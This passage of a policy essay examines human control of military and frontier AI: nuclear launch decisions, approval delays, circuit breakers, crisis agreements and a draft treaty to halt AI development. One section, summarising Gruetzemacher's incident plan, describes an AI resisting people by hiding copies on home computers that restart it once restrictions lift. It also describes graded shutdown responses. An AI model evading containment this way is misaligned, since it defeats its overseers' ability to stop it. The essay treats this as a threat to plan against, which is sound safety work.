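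The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is even vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control at all times, but it presented this as his view rather than an agreement and did not mention military decisions. Until Beijing confirms more, Bessent's version is best treated as an American account of the conversation.

The United Nations has asked for more than either pair of presidents promised. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted in December, calls for human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry orders to them. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies that rule out machines starting a decision to use these weapons, and lists "shortened action and response windows" among the dangers. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions,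 but every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

The United States voted against the resolution, a year after making a similar promise with China. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, American diplomats objected that the broader text might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States seems to object less to the promise itself than to other countries supervising it.

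The countries that most want such rules are generally not the ones that would have to change their behavior. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, 75 states that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for human control of them, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. Rules for non-nuclear weapons face a similar problem. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows broad support for regulation, but Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports that Russia was stalling the UN talks on the subject in November.

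### What an inspector could look for

Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI, where no instrument can detect whether a weapon will wait for an officer's approval. A government is unlikely to let a rival read its command software, and even if it did, operators could turn off the approval step after the inspectors left.

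Response times would expose some cheating. If an air-defence battery always fires within half a second, nobody is approving its shots. But a slower response doesn't prove that someone is, because software can be programmed to delay firing.

Nuclear powers have made an unverifiable promise about settings before. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. Neither could see the other's targeting data, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement was a friendly gesture, but it is hard to believe any planner relied on it.

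A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is somewhat more credible, because few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. The temptation to cheat is much greater with drones and air defences, where a second's delay may lose a fight.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may not be ready for formal limits but could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of restrictions. One example is a US-led declaration on responsible military AI, which 55 countries endorsed, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia also proposed an official dialogue between the United States and China on military AI. Talks could at least establish what each side means by "human control".

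### Approval in a few seconds

Requiring human approval may add little, even when the person approving acts in good faith. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a hypothetical intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea. An AI system identifies an attacking boat with 94% confidence and recommends a strike. The officer approves it, having had time to read the number but not to ask what might be wrong. Current Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons but doesn't specify how much that is.

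People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, especially under time pressure, which is called automation bias. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile. ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds and, in practice, could only watch.

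The value of human approval depends on how many mistakes the person catches. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and 60 are wrong. An officer who glances at each recommendation and catches one mistake in ten misses 54. If more time allowed the officer to catch six in ten, 24 would remain. A record of who approved each strike may help a court or an inquiry afterwards, but it doesn't undo the harm to people hit by mistake.

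The time available to approve each strike depends partly on staffing. One person approving a thousand strikes in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while ten people sharing the work would have more than 14 minutes. An armed force that uses AI to cut its targeting staff is choosing to have less time for review. A president facing a nuclear attack can't gain time by adding staff, because nobody can share the decision.

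### A five-second floor

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The figure comes mostly from studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds cannot form even a basic picture of the road. Their understanding improves with more time, but the gains shrink after about seven seconds. Combat research also found that soldiers became worse at telling friend from enemy when information about positions was about ten seconds old. ARI therefore chose a minimum between three and ten seconds.

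This is weak evidence for a weapons law. A driver needs to notice a lorry, while a naval officer may need to work out whether a radio signal comes from the boat in the picture. ARI does present five seconds as a minimum, which commanders could raise where civilians are nearby or the target is unclear.

The proposal exempts defences against projectiles already in flight, because systems such as Israel's Trophy, which protects tanks from rockets, have to fire within milliseconds. This exception is unavoidable, but it might well have covered the Patriot that hit the Tornado, because the system had classified the plane as a missile. A floor with this exception depends on the system identifying its target correctly, which is what the officer is supposed to check.

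Commanders could also waive the minimum wait before firing for operational reasons, and they would want to do so most often in a fast-moving battle. Even without a waiver, if a system recommends forty targets at once, a five-second wait satisfies the rule although the officer has had time to read about only one.

The main objection is that the slower side loses. ARI accepts that a five-second wait would be a disadvantage if China or Russia had no such rule, but points out that American forces already cope with delayed data and that ships' air defences leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The objection is stronger at short range. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 60 kilometres, so a ship that waits five seconds can still fire back long before it is hit. At three kilometres the missile arrives in ten seconds, and the wait takes up half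 that time.

Requiring automated systems to wait an extra five seconds before each move would give national leaders very little time to intervene. If two systems each take two seconds to respond to the other, ten moves would take 20 seconds without the delay and 70 seconds if both sides complied with it. Each move would have to take a full minute for leaders to have ten minutes before the tenth. The five-second delay might prevent an individual mistake, but stopping a chain of automated responses requires something closer to a halt.

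### How a stock exchange stops a crash

Stock exchanges have rules for halting trading, known as circuit breakers. The United States introduced them after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. The breakers did not stop the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

According to the joint report by the two American market regulators, an investment firm began selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures, contracts that track the stock market, at 2:32 that afternoon. Its program was set to account for 9% of recent trading, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and then sold them to each other. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the automated traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200.

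At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. This suggests that a five-second pause can interrupt a loop between machines, although one case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

The Chicago pause did not stop trading in individual shares, which went on falling for several minutes, some to a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to exchanges that had not. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a fall of at least 10%, and so late in the day even a 10% fall would not have halted trading.

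American regulators later tightened the rules, which now measure falls in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Individual shares have their own limits. For most large companies, a share may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

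The evidence on whether halts calm people is mixed. The 7% breaker stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The market finished those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. The halts did not prevent further losses, but the market never reached the 13% threshold. A review by the exchanges concluded that the breakers had worked as intended.

China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. Once the first halt ended, investors had good reason to sell before the market closed and they no longer could. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the gap of only two percentage points between the limits probably made it worse.

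Price limits on individual shares have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they triggered more than 1,200 trading pauses in American markets, and traders struggled to price funds that held paused shares.

### Why war has no circuit breaker

A financial exchange can halt all trading at once, so traders don't have to trust each other to stop. In a war, each side would have to stop its own weapons and hope that the enemy did the same. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot shut off either side's weapons, and the United States, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions.

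The lack of an exchange changes the calculation. Suppose that a mutual pause costs each side nothing, that continued fighting costs each side 10, and that a side that pauses alone loses 15 while its enemy loses only 2. If q is the chance that the enemy pauses, pausing is better only if

−15(1 − q) > −2q − 10(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. An exchange in effect makes q equal to 100%. Two hostile armed forces would have to reach 71% within seconds, while their weapons were still firing.

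States would also need to agree on when to stop. Stock traders can all see the same index, but no public number measures how far a battle has escalated. One side might count a jammed satellite as an attack while the other considered it routine. A planned halt could also have a magnet effect, in which a commander who expects fighting to stop at a certain level rushes to hit the most important targets first.

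A pause in war can also favor one side, unlike a trading halt, during which traders keep their shares. A damaged fleet can use the time to escape, and a hidden missile launcher can move.

A state can still build automatic pauses into its own systems without an enemy's consent. For example, software could stop an air-defence battery after three shots until an officer restarted it. That would limit the damage from a malfunction, but an enemy that discovered the limit could trigger the pause with three cheap decoys.

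### Rules of the road

Ships and aircraft can cause a crisis without firing. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Crews on both sides also made mock attacks, and the opposing captain had only seconds to guess whether an attack was real.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Ships watching the other navy must keep a safe distance, and crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres. Naval officers from both sides meet every year to go through complaints, which keeps most disputes away from politicians.

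The Incidents at Sea Agreement gives captains more time without imposing a delay, by removing some of the behaviour that forces them to decide quickly. Violations are easy to detect, because a crew can tell at once when another ship points a gun at it. Neither navy had to give up any ships. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the annual meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. But in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement covered the high seas, and the Soviet government considered those waters its own.

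The United States and China have had voluntary rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. At their November 2026 talks in Shanghai, the two militaries discussed improvements and agreed on topics for 2027, but the Chinese defense ministry's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026) does not name any new measure. The agreement on topics at least suggests that both sides expect to keep talking.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave around those of other countries. Such rules seem necessary because a drone that swerves towards a warship may be attacking, avoiding a wave or malfunctioning, and there may be nobody on board to explain the move by radio, as a captain could.

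A rule about visible behaviour might require uncrewed boats to stay 500 metres from foreign warships and to turn away if they lose contact with their operators. Other navies could check this with radar, without inspecting the boats' software. Such a rule is therefore much easier to verify than a promise about human approval, and it might achieve some of the same things.

An opponent can exploit predictable behaviour. If every American drone turned away at 500 metres, Chinese ships could drive them out of an area by sailing at them. States would therefore want to disclose some of their rules and keep others secret, and deciding which to disclose would take up much of the negotiation.

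Uncrewed systems can also make restraint easier. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, an argument that would have been much harder to make if a pilot had died.

### More time before a nuclear launch

The president has seven minutes to decide because of launch on warning, the option of firing the silo missiles before the enemy's warheads land. If a president gave up that option and relied on submarines to retaliate, the decision window would grow to at least an hour, and longer if the command system survived. A false alarm, whether from a faulty chip or an overconfident AI, would then be clear before the decision was due, because no warheads would have landed.

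The drawback is that an enemy could destroy most of the roughly 400 American silo missiles. Chambers and colleagues object that adversaries would know the option was gone. This matters less than it seems to, because American submarines carry about twice as many warheads as the silos do, and an attacker would still have to expect retaliation from them. The objection is stronger for a country whose submarines are few or easy to track.

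A president could end launch on warning by announcing it, but a rival could not check, and the next president could reverse it. Physical changes are more convincing. If technicians removed the warheads from silo missiles and stored them elsewhere, inspectors could see the result, and putting the warheads back would take days.

Those days could become dangerous in a crisis. A state that began to return its warheads would look as if it were preparing to attack, and its rival would have to hurry to return its own. This is again Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Leaving submarines armed at sea reduces the danger, since neither side could win by finishing first.

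Governments have slowed their forces without a treaty before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 missiles off round-the-clock alert. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that 503 Soviet missiles would come off alert. Relations were unusually good, and the American missiles were already due for retirement, but the two leaders acted within days, while a treaty would have taken years.

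For decades, China kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, which made a hasty launch almost impossible. The Pentagon reports that China is now moving towards launch on warning, with new silos and early-warning satellites. In a crisis over Taiwan, American and Chinese leaders might then both have only minutes to decide whether to launch, each relying on warning software that the other could not inspect.

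## Responses agreed before the crisis

Governments can also save time by deciding what to do before a crisis begins. In the invented example of an AI agent loose in American and Chinese networks, the two governments needed 18 hours to agree on what each would do, but would have needed only 3 if they had settled the details beforehand. A pre-agreed response needs a condition that triggers it, a judge who decides whether that condition holds, an action, a time limit and a way back to normal.

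If one part of an agreed response is missing, the other parts can be useless. In January 2020 the World Health Organization declared the coronavirus an international emergency, so there was a trigger and a judge. But no binding action followed, and each government improvised. Chatham House, a London think tank, treats the pandemic as an example of what the response to an AI crisis must avoid.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

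In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council passed a resolution agreeing to lift UN sanctions on the country. The resolution also contained a way to restore them, which diplomats call snapback.

| Part | Snapback |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A party to the deal reports "significant non-performance" |
| Judge | The party that makes the report |
| Action | Six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again |
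| Time limit | 30 days, unless the Council votes to keep the sanctions lifted |
| Way back | A new resolution, which any permanent member can veto |

Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. Under snapback, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so neither country could use its veto to block them.

Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the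 night of 27 September.

Snapback restored the sanctions in law automatically, but it did not ensure that governments complied. Iran, Russia and China said that the three European governments had no right to use it because they had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for disputes. Russia and China refused to treat the sanctions as binding, which matters because China buys most of Iran's exported oil. The United States had met a similar objection in 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal and 13 of the Council's 15 members said it could not. The resolution let any participant in the deal judge whether another had broken it, but did not say when a government stopped being a participant.

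The snapback option was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then or lose it, regardless of how the talks were going. Snapback bypassed the veto as its designers intended, but it did not settle the dispute, and war followed five months later.

### Why most alarms would be false

Thirty days is enough time to check a report, but an AI emergency might leave only minutes. States would then have to respond before they could check whether the alarm was false.

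Suppose a real emergency happens on one day in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of emergencies but wrongly sounds on 1% of quiet days. Over 1,000 days, it gives on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. The detector is quite accurate, but emergencies are so rare that its false alarms outnumber them.

Let delay in a real emergency cost 100, and let c be the cost of responding to a false alarm. Over the 1,000 days, an automatic response saves 95 on average and wastes 9.99c. It pays only if

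c < 95 / 9.99 ≈ 9.5

A second detector helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. When both sound, the alarm is real about 90% of the time, although the pair misses one emergency in ten. The table uses invented costs to compare three responses after one alarm and after both.

| Response | Cost if mistaken | Loss prevented if real | Average gain after one alarm | Average gain after both |
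|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the suspect system | 1 | 50 | +3 | +45 |
| Close the data centre | 10 | 80 | −2 | +71 |
| Shut down national networks | 40 | 100 | −28 | +86 |

After one alarm, only the least disruptive response is worth making automatic. It allows time for the second check, which can justify more disruptive ones. Bank regulators already use such automatic first steps. Chatham House notes that under rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, a large bank whose score passes a threshold automatically gets closer supervision and must hold more capital. If the score is misleading, the bank loses some profit but stays open.

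Real detectors often share blind spots, so a second alarm may add less than the table suggests. The sums also assume that the second check arrives before most of the damage is done.

### Containing an AI that nobody controls

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes graded responses to catastrophic incidents. The responses depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting people or a group of systems has run out of control by accident.

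| Severity | An AI is resisting people | Systems have failed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, required human checks |
| Class 1 | Cutting networks, closing computing clusters | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and factories | Shutdowns across several countries |

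For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which reset quickly. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. If an AI resists, officials should authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for it because a false alarm would do so much harm, except in extreme cases where people had lost the ability to respond. The false-alarm calculation supports the general rule, because even when both detectors sound, one alarm in ten would shut off the power unnecessarily.

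The plan is strongest on recovery. A contained AI might have hidden copies of itself on home computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once governments lift their restrictions. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to remove the threat before they restore services, and to restart computers in a limited "safe mode" while they check that it is gone.

Its main weakness is that it leaves out detection, so officials may have to choose a column before they know whether an AI is resisting them. Isolating the suspect system is a sensible first step whether or not it is resisting. Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power for a shutdown, partly because leaders who expect less damage will be more willing to order one. These preparations lower c in the false-alarm formula.

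### Treaties in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft AI treaties now and keep them ready for a crisis. Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators. American officials had led the drafting years before governments were ready to accept the amendment, and having a finished text made agreement quicker. For AI, they suggest drafting separate modules that governments could combine to fit the event, and setting "red lines" that would activate particular procedures.

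Governments would agree early on the main duties and general terms of enforcement, but could leave hard questions about enforcement, sovereignty and sharing the costs for later. This makes drafting easier, but governments may then have to negotiate the judge and the penalties during the crisis, when they have least time. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that whether governments use any draft will depend on political will at the time.

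One study of past crises suggests when governments might have the will to act together. In 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. During the coronavirus pandemic, governments disagreed about the virus's origin and blamed each other. An AI that attacked Chinese power companies from American servers would look more like the pandemic.

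### If-then commitments and emergency powers

Companies have made a simpler kind of promise, known as an if-then commitment, to add protections or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk limits and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

These promises can work quickly because a company needs nobody's consent to hold back a model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But each company judges its own compliance, and outsiders cannot easily see whether it is using an unreleased model internally. A promise may also allow exceptions. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable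 safeguards.

Governments can order a shutdown. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend emergency powers that become available automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and open international channels, within limits set by the courts. A false alarm does less harm under this design because officials still decide whether to use the powers.

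Governments already have some relevant powers. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though a recall will not reach copies already downloaded. A 1934 American law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is unclear whether this would cover a data centre. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has the best time limits. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them, so a government must repeatedly seek Parliament's approval to keep its powers.

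### A draft agreement to halt AI development

Shutting down one dangerous model would not stop developers from training a stronger one. Barnett and Scher of the non-profit MIRI want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI, before they agree that a halt is needed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, is a much fuller one.

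The proposed limits depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. A training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and one between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover models that were already old by the end of 2026. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses could get exemptions.

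Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues estimate how long it would take to register groups of different sizes, and how long each group would take to do an illegal amount of training.

| Chips (equivalent to H100s) | Time to reach the training limit | Expected registration |
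|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Starting with the largest groups makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Satellites can detect their buildings, power lines and heat. But the estimate for the smallest groups far exceeds the draft's 120-day deadline.

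A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Once the agreement's executive council called for an inspection, the government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. A site with 100,000 chips could finish an illegal training run in that time, but its owner could hardly hide the chips.

The more serious problem is the judge. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve each inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it within 12 hours. (No member has ever requested one.)

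A limit on computation also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and could escape monitoring altogether. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Its technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the council would have to approve the change within 30 days.

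Enforcing the research ban would depend on interviews, auditors inside companies and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make enforcement conceivable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that who does the checking affects both security and the chance of political agreement. The paper does not settle where to draw the line between legal and illegal research, the question that would probably cause the most disputes.

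The responses differ greatly in speed. In this comparison, the registration times are MIRI's and the others are rough estimates.

| Response | Time to carry it out | How another government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one AI system | Minutes | The operator's records |
| Close a large data centre | Minutes to hours | Heat and power use, within hours or days |
| Split up national networks | Hours, if rehearsed | Lost connections, within minutes |
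| Hold back a new model | Immediately | Easy for public release, hard for internal use |
| Register large groups of chips | Days | Satellites and inspections |
| Register the smallest groups covered | Up to two years | Sales records and informers |
| Stop research | Months to pass the laws | Interviews, never with certainty |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt doesn't exist. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Yet MIRI's draft would require a government to hand over copies of any monitored model on request. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and build up to the full agreement as concern grows.

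### Promises broken under pressure

A government may agree to a penalty in calm times and then refuse it when it is due. In 1997 members of the European Union agreed that euro countries could face fines if their budget deficits stayed above 3% of GDP. France and Germany broke the limit a few years later, and in November 2003 the finance ministers, who decided whether to penalize countries, suspended the procedure against them. In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule, much as snapback does, so that a fine would take effect unless a large majority blocked it. Spain and Portugal were the next to face fines, and in 2016 the EU set those fines at zero.

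The better reply to this objection is to choose promises that a government will still want to keep. If a runaway agent is attacking American hospitals as well as Chinese ones, Washington has its own reasons to shut down the servers. A promise to stop a project that might win the race is much harder to keep. MIRI's draft allows a state to leave with 12 months' notice if it gives up or disables its chips, but a state that left to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to meet that condition.

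An agreement can be informative even if a government breaks it. If it has promised to admit inspectors within 24 hours and refuses, its rivals learn something from the refusal a day after asking, while without the agreement they might have spent months wondering.

### Triggers that people can game

People tend to stay just within a limit. A company could stop training at 99% of the limit, or divide its chips into groups of 15. States do the same with deadlines. North Korea had to give three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993 it gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In 2003 it announced that it only had to wait the remaining day.

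The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids splitting up chips to evade the rules, and presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The power to change the limits overnight would also help, but it would make the rules less predictable for honest companies.

An enemy could also set off a trigger on purpose. If a pattern of network traffic automatically disconnected American data centres, China could imitate that pattern during a crisis over Taiwan to make the United States disconnect its own data centres. Keeping triggers secret would make this harder, but two governments cannot coordinate their responses around a trigger that only one of them knows. The practical answer is again to limit automatic action to steps that do little damage and are easy to reverse, since an enemy then gains little by causing them.

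### The timetables of 1914

The classic example of the danger of rigid plans is Russia's mobilisation at the start of the First World War. On 29 July 1914 Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. His generals objected that mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would ruin the plan for mobilising against Germany as well, and the Tsar gave way the next day.

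Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so Russian mobilisation put Germany under time pressure. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and declared war on it on 1 August. Wilhelm briefly hoped that France might stay out and asked for the whole army to go east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. The army went west through Belgium, which brought Britain into the war.

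Historians disagree about how much the timetables were to blame. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the leaders understood what mobilisation meant and chose to risk war. But the plans left them with poor alternatives, and nobody had prepared a way to stop once the trains were moving.

The comparison fits some AI plans better than others. A government that closes its own data centres doesn't threaten its neighbour, so the neighbour has no reason to hurry. But MIRI's draft also allows "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, including cyberattacks and air strikes, and these create a danger similar to that of other threats of sabotage. The draft treats force as a last resort and requires the attacker to announce its purpose and its conditions for stopping. Members also promise not to regard a measured attack as a provocation. Stating the conditions for stopping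 is an improvement on 1914, but a state is unlikely to keep that promise after one of its data centres is bombed.

### The pledges of 2026

The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, includes one commitment that would help in an emergency. Developers promise to build in ways of shutting down the models they run, including models still in training or used only by their own staff (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The commitment therefore covers the period before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

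The declaration does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism, who decides, or how soon. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential but agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

Government.nl lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the Call, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The Call therefore covers two of the three companies with the strongest public models, but not the two leading governments.

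Britain hopes to involve more countries. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain wanted to take international AI rules to the G20, which includes the United States and China and will be chaired by Britain in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure would help governments notice an emergency, but none of the four subjects covers how to respond to one. Britain could still add a trigger and an agreed action during the negotiations, but it would risk losing the governments it most needs.

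Companies can slow down without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A company that does this alone may lose ground. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

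A joint pause would reduce that cost, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

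Wilkinson and colleagues want companies to agree on "competition-proof" procedures for a crisis, but the lawsuit may well make the companies' lawyers reluctant. Guidance could at least distinguish sharing warnings, which helps every company's customers, from agreeing to delay products. For a shutdown, a government order would be safer than a private agreement, because companies can obey it without agreeing anything with their rivals.
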